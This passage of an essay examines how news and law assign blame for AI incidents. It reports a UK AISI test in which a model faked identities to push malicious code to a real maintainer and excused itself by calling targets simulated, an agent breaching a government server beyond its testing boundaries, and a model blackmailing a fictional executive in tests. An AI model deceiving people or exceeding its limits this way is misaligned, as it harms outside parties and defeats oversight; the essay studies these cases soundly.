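A reasonable objection is that the agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, which would make its lie much less serious. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

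*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AISI's simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

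These replications were simulations, so they can't establish what the model took to be real in July, but they do make the innocent explanation much weaker. If a model concludes that its targets are imaginary whenever that conclusion is convenient, people outside the test have little protection. Anthropic did not rely on that excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called its model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty."

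Describing its models' part in the tests by AISI and Irregular, OpenAI wrote that testing configurations and improving capabilities had "allowed for model activity to extend beyond their intended testing boundaries." That sentence doesn't attribute desires to the models, so it should satisfy a critic of anthropomorphism, but it also does not mention any lie, break-in or person. A reader who stopped there would learn less than one who had read that an AI went rogue, although the rest of the statement is more specific.

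In its apology to Australians, OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge." The company admitted fault elsewhere in the apology, but this wording makes the breach sound like a shared problem, when OpenAI was responsible for leaving an internal agent unwatched on the open internet.

### "It only did what the user asked"

Denying that an agent has any agency can also protect a company. If agents do exactly what people tell them, the person who gave the instruction looks responsible for the result. Suppose a customer asks an agent like the one in the Medicare case for figures on medicine spending, and the agent breaks into a government server. The company that sold the agent could insist that it is only a tool and that the customer was using it. But the customer never asked for a break-in and had no way of knowing one was likely, whereas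 the company had trained the agent and could have tested it.

xAI took a similar line when it blamed "bad actors" for the images that Grok produced. It had a better case than this imaginary company would, because those users had at least asked for the images. OpenAI could not have used the argument in Australia, since its own researchers were the users.

In the British tests, AISI's staff were the users, and they did make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes early on that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Both facts are relevant, and a less candid company could have blamed the incident on them alone. AISI (2026) accepted its share of responsibility in October, writing that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, but it also treated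 the model's failure to respect its limits as a contributing cause. Blaming only the model, or only the people who ran it, would leave one of those causes unfixed.

Under Malle's path to blame, one can ask both what the agent was pursuing and whether a company had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second, and a reporter can put both in one article. Experiments are needed to measure how much the wording changes readers' judgments, and whether "the AI did it" works as a defense is a legal question.

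### One headline, rewritten

TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) has a headline that is better than most. It continues by reporting the attempt to deceive real developers into approving malicious code, so readers learn what the agent did and which company built it. They don't learn who was running the test or what those people had switched on and off. Here is a version of the same length, 18 words:

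*Unasked, Anthropic AI faked identities to push malicious code after UK testers gave it internet access, disabled safeguards*

Cutting "went rogue during a cyber test" leaves room in the headline for the testers and their two decisions. "Unasked" makes clear that the agent acted without being asked, which the critics' preferred wording tends to leave out. The headline still omits that a maintainer refused the code. That belongs in the first sentence of the story, because the refusal is why the attack failed.

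## What experiments show about who gets blamed

Rewriting a headline is worthwhile only if the wording affects whom readers blame. Critics of words like "rogue" assume it does, but Freire and colleagues note that controlled and long-term studies are still needed to establish how much human-like framing matters.

Psychologists' findings on how people blame machines look contradictory. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, review several studies in which people blamed AI systems more than humans, one in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation, and one from health care that found little difference. Part of the reason is that the experimenters changed different things. Some changed only the vocabulary, some changed how much of a mind the system seemed to have, and some changed the list of parties that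 participants could blame. A sensational news story can change all three at once, but their effects differ.

### Changing only the words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of wording most directly. The researchers chose three articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon, and edited excerpts from each set into two packets with the same content. The human-like packets used verbs that people associate with human activity and described the AI system as acting, while the neutral packets presented it as a tool. For example, according to the human-like packet on language models, nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version refers to "the mechanisms behind them."

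The final sample was 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each participant read one packet. Before reading it, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible in six short cases of harm. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. After reading the packet, participants ranked the same three parties in six new cases.

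The human-like and neutral packets had almost the same effect on these rankings. On a scale from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least), the AI system's average rank rose by about 0.01 among readers of the human-like packets and by about 0.02 among readers of the neutral ones.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference, but it can't provide evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

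BF₀₁ = P(data | wording makes no difference) ÷ P(data | wording makes some difference)

The factor multiplies the odds a person gave to "no difference" before seeing the data, as in the odds calculation for Grok's apology. Hou and colleagues treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong.

| Party whose rank might have changed | Bayes factor for "no difference" | Where a person who began at 50 percent should end up |
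|---|---|---|
| User | 6.67 | 87 percent |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 86 percent |
| AI system | 7.32 | 88 percent |

These figures combine both technologies. For language models alone, the factors for the user (2.64) and the AI system (2.82) are just below 3. This shortfall matters because most well-known rumors concern chatbots and agents built on language models, not Netflix recommendations.

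The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that any real effect on the rankings would usually be no more than about a quarter of a rank. When they halved that figure, the evidence for "no difference" weakened. For the developer's rank in the language-model packets, the factor fell from 4.91 to 2.60. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a sizable effect than against a tiny one.

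The near-null result is good evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, in which reading that a model "thinks" makes people go easier on its developer. It is weaker evidence about headlines, because the packets were calm explainers that described no incident, and all participants then judged cases with the same plain wording. The experiment tested whether the vocabulary of a general article affects a later, unrelated judgment, not whether "Grok apologizes" changes whom a reader blames for the images that Grok produced.

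Ranking is also a coarse measure. Someone who holds the developer 60 percent responsible, the user 30 and the AI 10 could shift to 45, 30 and 25 without changing the order. The whole task took an average of 38 minutes, whereas people read about AI for years. Hou and colleagues point out that a small effect could build up with repeated exposure, or matter because so many people encounter this kind of language.

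### The Doomsday texts

A separate group of 97 participants read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. It contained unedited wording from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on tests in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. The researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

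Participants' average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change), and they lost confidence in safety testing (36.87). But their rankings of who was responsible for harm barely changed. The evidence favored no change for the user (Bayes factor of 4.83) and the developer or deployer (3.27), and it was inconclusive for the AI system.

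These results compare the same people before and after reading, without a control group, and most of the questions were different the second time, though the question about society was the same. These weaknesses probably don't explain the loss of confidence in safety testing, because the other four groups answered the same questions and their confidence rose.

The Doomsday readers became more worried about AI but did not shift blame between the company, the user and the machine. This is a little surprising, since one of the texts they read described an AI system that schemes. Perhaps they saw no connection between a model that blackmails and a chatbot that gets a restaurant's menu wrong. Hou and colleagues also say that these readers described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterward, but the Bayes factor they report for this is below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

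### Changing who made the decision

Carro and Lagnado varied the events in a story instead of the vocabulary, and blame ratings changed a great deal. Participants from Britain and the United States read one of three versions, all about a user and an AI system involved in the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happens in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
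|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money as a way to gain influence, and chooses to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants assigned no more blame to an AI that wanted power, the scenario closest to science fiction, than to one that took a criminal shortcut to a goal somebody had given it. Blame depended on whether the user or the AI had chosen the crime.

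This suggests that the most damaging change to a story about AI is leaving out the user's instruction. That omission turns the first version of the story into the second or third, which is roughly what happened when news outlets left out the request behind Grok's apology. Choosing verbs carefully can't fix this, because readers who don't know about the instruction have no reason to blame the person who gave it.

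The effect probably isn't the same size in those cases, though. The user in the first version intends a crime, so the 37-point gap in blame reflects guilt as well as control. Neither the researchers who gave GPT-4 its plan to hire a human nor the person who asked Grok to apologize intended a crime.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants gave the person about 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. Humans got more blame than AIs in both roles, with 94 points against 74 for hacking and 50 against 25 for giving the same harmless instruction. People blame machines, but they seem to hold them to a lower standard than humans, or to doubt that machines act as freely.

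So far, participants could blame only the user and the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the system, participants rated it as highly responsible for the harm, even though it was far removed from the hacking. They judged it about as harshly when it had run no safety tests as when it had seen worrying results and released the product anyway. Adding the company mostly reduced the blame on the user, while blame on the AI hardly changed.

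Carro and Lagnado contrast this with Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, since their participants did hold somebody responsible. Matthias was asking whether such blame is fair, so finding that people feel it doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that ordinary readers will blame a developer if they learn from the story what it did. These vignettes described the company's negligence explicitly, whereas the gap in Claude's safety training took a year to become public.

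The way a story describes the technology can also reduce the blame people place on its user. In a final experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money received 28 points of blame, compared with 50 in the earlier version with a single AI. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the second group was several years older on average, so the AI's design may not explain the whole difference. But participants could give everyone 100 points, so they didn't have to blame the user less in order to blame both parts of the AI.

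### Giving the AI a personality

*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) reports an early experiment that used publicized AI failures. When the story ended in a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but no more to the organization, the programmer or the users. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI also attributed more wrongness to it. However, fewer than half of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred, so they may have been reluctant to accuse any human of it.

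Earlier research on robots had similar findings. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another experiment it reports, people gave a robot that behaved autonomously more of the blame or credit, even when that behavior had contributed nothing to the outcome.

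A correlation between perceived mind and blame doesn't show which causes the other, since people who are angry at a machine may start to see intentions in it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) therefore varied how much of a mind the AI appeared to have. One scenario was based on a real case at Stanford's medical center in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received early doses of a COVID-19 vaccine and the leadership blamed "very complex algorithms." In the study's version, some participants read about an ordinary AI program that decided who got vaccinated. Others read about an AI described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*.

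Participants blamed the AI somewhat more when it had a personality, rating its fault at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 when it didn't. They did not blame the company less. Its score was 6.0 with the personality and 5.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Joo then ran a similar experiment in which participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among five parties. In the scenario, an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as being named Tony and liking to play the guitar, its average share was 10.2 percent, up from 5.8 percent without the description. The company's share fell from 29.5 percent to 23.2 percent.

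So a personality seemed to protect the company only when blame had to add up to 100. This is partly because, with a fixed total, every point given to Tony has to come from someone else, whereas a person using separate scales can be angry at both Tony and the company. Public anger is more like the separate scales. The fixed total is closer to how a court divides up fault or, in the extreme case, to a headline that names only one culprit.

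The evidence for this protective effect is weak. Only 101 people took part in the second experiment, and Joo used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. The usual two-sided tests would roughly double both values and put them above the conventional limit of .05. A one-sided test is also hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which human party would benefit. Even Tony got a smaller average share of the blame than any other party, including the government.

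Joo's results don't necessarily contradict those of Hou and colleagues. Hou's team changed the verbs and kept the facts the same, while Joo told participants that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. If a system had those abilities, they would be a fairly good reason to blame it. Readers may pay more attention to claims about what an AI can do than to the wording used to describe it.

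### Wanting to punish a machine

People who blame an AI sometimes also want to punish it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think these agents had any mental state. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let machines own the assets needed to pay a fine.

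Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review the small amount of other research. In one experiment, participants discovered that a computer program had divided a shared fund unfairly and gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less. They recognized afterward that money means nothing to a computer. People evidently feel the impulse to punish a machine without first deciding whether it can suffer.

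Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the victims of an AI system see a court punish somebody, or nobody, and still feel that whoever was responsible went unpunished. This worry is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested what would satisfy victims. Deleting the system is one possible punishment, but Ungless and colleagues point out that people may not see deletion as a harm. If they did, a company could delete an old model as punishment and lose little.

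### Removing the AI from the list

A court can't currently assign fault to an AI system, so people who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else before it can affect a verdict. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom they choose. They recruited 199 mock jurors in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified legal definition of fault, under which a party is at fault if it acted carelessly, the harm would not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable.

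Each mock juror judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss, for a total of 398 records. In one lawsuit, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deletes a neighbor's business data from the server they share. In another, a chatbot reveals a novelist's unpublished manuscript after an editor uploads it. The third concerns a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, and the fourth concerns a weight-loss plan.

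The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

In the first round, 69 of 190 jurors (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Jurors assigned it fault in 97 of the 389 records that passed an attention check, and none in the other three quarters, even though it was on the list. They blamed the AI more often in the cases where its output had contributed to the harm, giving it some fault in 37 percent of the records on the deleted data and 40 percent of those on the manuscript. They did so in 16 percent of the records on the kidnapping and 10 percent of those on the diet, where the evidence did not show that its output had contributed.

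One juror assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." Another gave the AI 35 percent, reasoning that the AI could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to." Both jurors understood that the company had built the product, but only the second counted that as part of the company's conduct.

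Nguyen and colleagues use *blame leakage* to mean blame that shifts from the AI to the victim or the user, rather than to the deployer, once the AI can no longer be blamed. Three jurors in the manuscript case are easy to compare because they gave identical answers in the first round.

| Answer (percent of fault) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, with the AI on the list | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
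| Juror who gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | n/a |
| Juror who scaled up everyone's share | 12 | 47 | 41 | n/a |
| Juror who moved blame away from the deployer | 25 | 30 | 45 | n/a |

Scaling up the shares means dividing each one by the 85 points that remain after removing the AI's 15, then multiplying by 100. The deployer's 40 becomes about 47 (40 ÷ 85 × 100), so the deployer picks up only 7 of the AI's 15 points. The user gets 6 and the victim gets 2. The juror who did this gave a reason that sounds fair: "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". But if a court subtracts the victim's share from a $100,000 award, those 2 points cost the novelist $2,000. The last row's juror would have cost the novelist $15,000.

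Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage in two ways. The first count assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share of the blame. On that assumption, blame leaked in 71 of 97 records (73 percent), going to the victim in 23, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. The second count accepts scaling up and treats only blame beyond that as a leak, which lowers the number to 26 of 95 records (27 percent). It leaves out two records in which jurors gave the AI all of the fault, because there was nothing to scale. Both counts ignore very small changes.

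The gap between 73 and 27 percent reflects a disagreement about who should answer for an AI system's share of the blame, which the data can't settle. Assigning that whole share to the deployer makes sense if a deployer is responsible for its product as an employer is for its staff. It makes less sense in the kidnapping case, where nobody could show that the company's software had produced the recording the scammer used. But about 72 of the 97 records came from the two cases in which the product had contributed to the harm, so the higher figure doesn't come mainly from blaming innocent companies too little.

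The two figures are about 18 and 7 percent when calculated as a share of all records, including those in which jurors never blamed the AI. Some of the leakage may also reflect jurors changing their minds. Nguyen and colleagues reminded jurors of their earlier answers, but no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so it's hard to know how many would have revised their answers anyway. At least one juror reasoned as a critic of the companies would hope, writing that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden."

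The experiment only partly resembles the collapse of a false rumor, because these jurors still believed that the AI had done something wrong and a legal rule made them place the blame elsewhere. By contrast, people who learned that the FAA's new AI tool had nothing to do with the November ground stop also learned that a router had caused it. A correction that identifies the real cause lets people know what to blame, but if they are told only that the AI can't be responsible, they have to choose, and the person who typed the prompt is the easiest choice.

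Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether jurors who saw more of a mind in AI blamed it more. At the end, they asked jurors how capable the AI systems they used every day were of planning, controlling themselves, and feeling pain or pleasure, using questions adapted from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The correlation with blame was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Both margins of error included zero.

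This finding does not necessarily contradict Joo's, because the two studies measured different things. Joo attributed a mind to the particular AI that had caused the harm, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in general. Two thirds of the jurors rated AI at zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Some jurors also explained their verdicts without mentioning a mind, writing that the AI had shown a lack of care, the standard they had just learned for people and companies. People can find a machine at fault in that sense without believing it has a mind.

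### Drivers and their cars

Driving experiments show that blame depends heavily on which human is available to take it. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This seems to conflict with a 2020 study by Awad and other colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues note that people in that study blamed the automated system less when it shared the driving with a human and both made mistakes.

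The results are compatible if people look first for a human who did something wrong. The human driver in Awad's study had made a mistake and was sitting in the car. The user in Carro and Lagnado's story had only asked for money, and the AI got most of the blame.

People also blame the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that those drivers could not reasonably have avoided, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Someone who only supervises a car tends to lose track of the road, and a sudden failure doesn't leave enough time to recover. This is an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the driver takes the blame although the manufacturer chose to rely on a supervising driver.

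People may answer differently when asked who should pay for harm than when asked who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues summarize a 2023 experiment by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

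## Laws on the defense that the AI did it

Courts and legislatures mostly agree with Lima's respondents that people or companies should pay for harm caused by machines. They have had more trouble deciding who should pay, and what should happen when the party most at fault has no money. Hardly any defendant seems to have argued in court that an AI system alone was responsible, and the most famous example is less clear than commonly believed.

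### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights both ways and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

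British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making the statement, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it had cost Moffatt money. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five, and he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't.

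Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot." Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website.

He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and at the bereavement rate they would have cost $969.48, not $979.48.

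Air Canada may never have made the claim that the case is famous for. "Separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that, taken literally, would also excuse the airline from answering for its human staff. A BBC article then presented the phrase as a quotation from the airline, which is another instance of sharpening. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for state senators considering a ban on blaming AI, reprinted that passage as its one example of a company trying the defense.

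### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm." It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm, including developers, deployers and ordinary customers.

All other defenses survive. Take the mock jurors' case of the restaurant owner whose AI system deletes a neighbor's data from a shared server. If the neighbor sued the AI company, the law would sort the company's possible arguments like this:

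| The company's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The AI deleted the files by itself, so the company isn't liable | No |
| The files were already lost before the AI touched the server | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that it would delete a neighbor's files | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The restaurant owner gave it access to the whole server | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault |
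| The neighbor ignored emails recommending backups | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault |

Defendants could revive much of the forbidden defense by arguing that the AI's actions were unforeseeable. An early legislative analysis, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), predicted that they would make this argument, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." But the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), senators clarified on September 2 which defenses and evidence would still be allowed. The final text expressly permits evidence on foreseeability.

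So a lawyer who can't argue that the agent acted alone can still argue that nobody could have expected what it did. This defense is close to Matthias's responsibility gap. Its success will depend largely on whether courts ask if the company could have foreseen this exact harm or only harm of this general kind.

The ban itself probably changes little. The Assembly committee described the defense as theoretical, apparently never used in California and unlikely to succeed. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted it, but Air Canada, the legislature's example, was using a chatbot on its own website. Victims still have to prove every part of their case, so the bill doesn't create the strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, that TechNet feared. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded to senators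 that the bill wouldn't make anything easier for plaintiffs to prove.

The best argument for AB 316 is that it saves time. One of its sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, did not want families to wait through decades of lawsuits for an answer to a basic question. That is a fair point, but although the law prevents a company from escaping blame by pointing to the AI, it does not specify which human should be blamed instead. The mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI often blamed the user or the victim, and AB 316 would not prevent that.

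Concern for children motivated the bill more than stories about autonomous AI did. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quoted Krell on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide." The sponsors also wrote mostly about children.

But the Assembly committee's analysis did repeat one such story, stating that GPT-4 had hired a TaskRabbit worker to get past a captcha, and cited a book by Harari. It left out that researchers had given the model the plan. The story appeared in a background passage on loss of control, so it may have added to the sense that AI is hard to control, but the committee's argument for the bill didn't depend on it. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

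### Dividing a $100,000 loss

When several parties share the fault, the victim's payment depends on how the law divides the bill. *Proportionate liability* makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. *Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. For a defendant such as an AI company, the most it can have to pay is:

proportionate: loss × company's share of fault

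joint and several: loss × (100 percent − victim's share of fault)

The victim receives the same total under both rules unless one of the defendants can't pay. Under joint and several liability, a company that pays the whole bill can try to recover the other defendant's share, but it gets nothing if that defendant is broke. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the victim or the solvent defendant bears that risk.

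This matters when people blame a machine. In the manuscript case, each of the three jurors had first put 15 percent of the fault on the AI system. Suppose the novelist lost $100,000 and the editor who uploaded the manuscript has no money.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15 percent | Final fault: novelist / company / editor | Novelist collects under proportionate liability | Novelist collects under joint and several liability |
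|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled up everyone's share | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame away from the company | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The third juror's choice leaves the novelist $25,000 worse off than the first juror's under proportionate liability, and $15,000 worse off under joint and several liability. The $15,000 gap is due entirely to the extra fault assigned to the novelist. Joint and several liability protects victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims.

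Some places follow a harsher rule called *contributory negligence*, under which victims with any fault collect nothing. Under that rule, the novelist would get nothing from any of these jurors. California already applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but not to pain and suffering.

### A proposed exception for careless companies and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American states should apply joint and several liability whenever two or more parties have carelessly deployed or used generative AI and caused a single harm that nobody can divide between them. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability, already make a similar exception for some cases of toxic pollution. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the exception for AI would give companies a stronger reason to prevent harm and to insure against it.

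The main objection is that a party could pay far more than its share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a wealthy defendant with 1 percent of the fault who might have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the defendant with 98 percent has too little money. They also accept that the exception could burden small companies and slow innovation, but think the benefits justify this. The Assembly committee had raised the same concern about innovation while discussing AB 316.

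The exception also creates a less obvious problem because it covers users as well as companies. If the AI company were a bankrupt start-up, a slightly careless restaurant owner with a house could owe nearly the whole sum.

Some states reduce this unfairness by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. But with a threshold of 51 percent, the company in the manuscript case would owe the full damages only under the first juror's verdict, because the other two jurors shifted enough blame elsewhere to bring its share below 51 percent.

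Jurors might also invent fault to make a rich company pay. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues ran a third round in which they told some jurors about a rule with a sharp cutoff and let everyone watch a calculator turn percentages into dollars. Jurors who knew about a cutoff crossed it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among those who didn't. One raised the company's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, the point at which the company owed the full damages. That juror assumed the company had suggested the manuscript would be safe, a detail that wasn't in the case.

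Crossings were rare, which supports the proposal. But the researchers deliberately didn't tell jurors who could afford to pay, so jurors couldn't know that the victim needed help. Real jurors may guess that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

Another solution would be to treat an AI system like an employee. An employer generally has to pay for an employee's careless work even if the employer did nothing wrong. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent. The court added the two figures, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. If courts did the same with AI, the deployer would bear the AI's share of the fault, as happened with the first juror in the manuscript case.

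Employers can avoid liability, though, when workers act outside the scope of their duties. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of "rogue AI" would make the same argument. Calling the AI "rogue" would support that argument, while findings like AISI's, that Mythos 5 was still pursuing its assigned task, would weaken it.

### Colorado, the European Union and Congress

Colorado has done nearly the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues recommend. A law signed on May 14, 2026, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). When someone sues over discrimination by such a tool, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed.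 Mondaq's *Colorado replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the law adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists, and that a developer isn't liable if the deployer used the tool for something other than its intended purpose.

Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully costs an applicant $100,000, and the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer and 30 percent on the employer. If the developer has gone out of business, the applicant may collect only $30,000. However, the law voids contracts that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory conduct, so a powerful developer can't require the employers who buy its tool to cover the developer's liability.

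This rule replaced a stricter 2024 law, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that the federal government's AI Litigation Task Force joined xAI's suit against the older law in April, which added pressure. The rule did not come from stories about machines acting alone.

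The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is tougher on companies. It applies to products released from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Nguyen and colleagues note that when two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them.

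One of the directive's introductory paragraphs also says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. This is a more direct answer than AB 316 to the defense that the AI did it, because it also addresses the argument that nobody could have expected the behavior. But the directive protects private individuals and excludes data used for work, so it wouldn't help the restaurant owner's neighbor. The EU wrote the directive mainly to update a 1985 law for software and online shopping.

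The US Congress has several proposals but no law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A Senate draft goes further and would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*.

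AI agents can now harm third parties. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, and the GitHub maintainer had no agreement with Anthropic or AISI. How much the SAFE AI Act would help such third parties depends on whether they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Of these measures, the SAFE AI Act is most clearly connected to AI systems acting without permission, and its sponsors cited real incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Her statement blames the companies, even though it describes the models as breaking out.

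### Making the machine a person

Legislators could also make it possible to sue the machine. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for damage they caused. Corporations are a precedent, since they aren't human but can own money, and a court can order them to pay.

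A robot with legal personhood would have only the money somebody gave it. If its maker provided $20,000 of insurance and the robot caused a $100,000 loss, the victim would be $80,000 short unless the maker was also liable. The European Parliament suggested personhood alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could reduce the shortfall. But if those covered the loss, it is hard to see what personhood would add.

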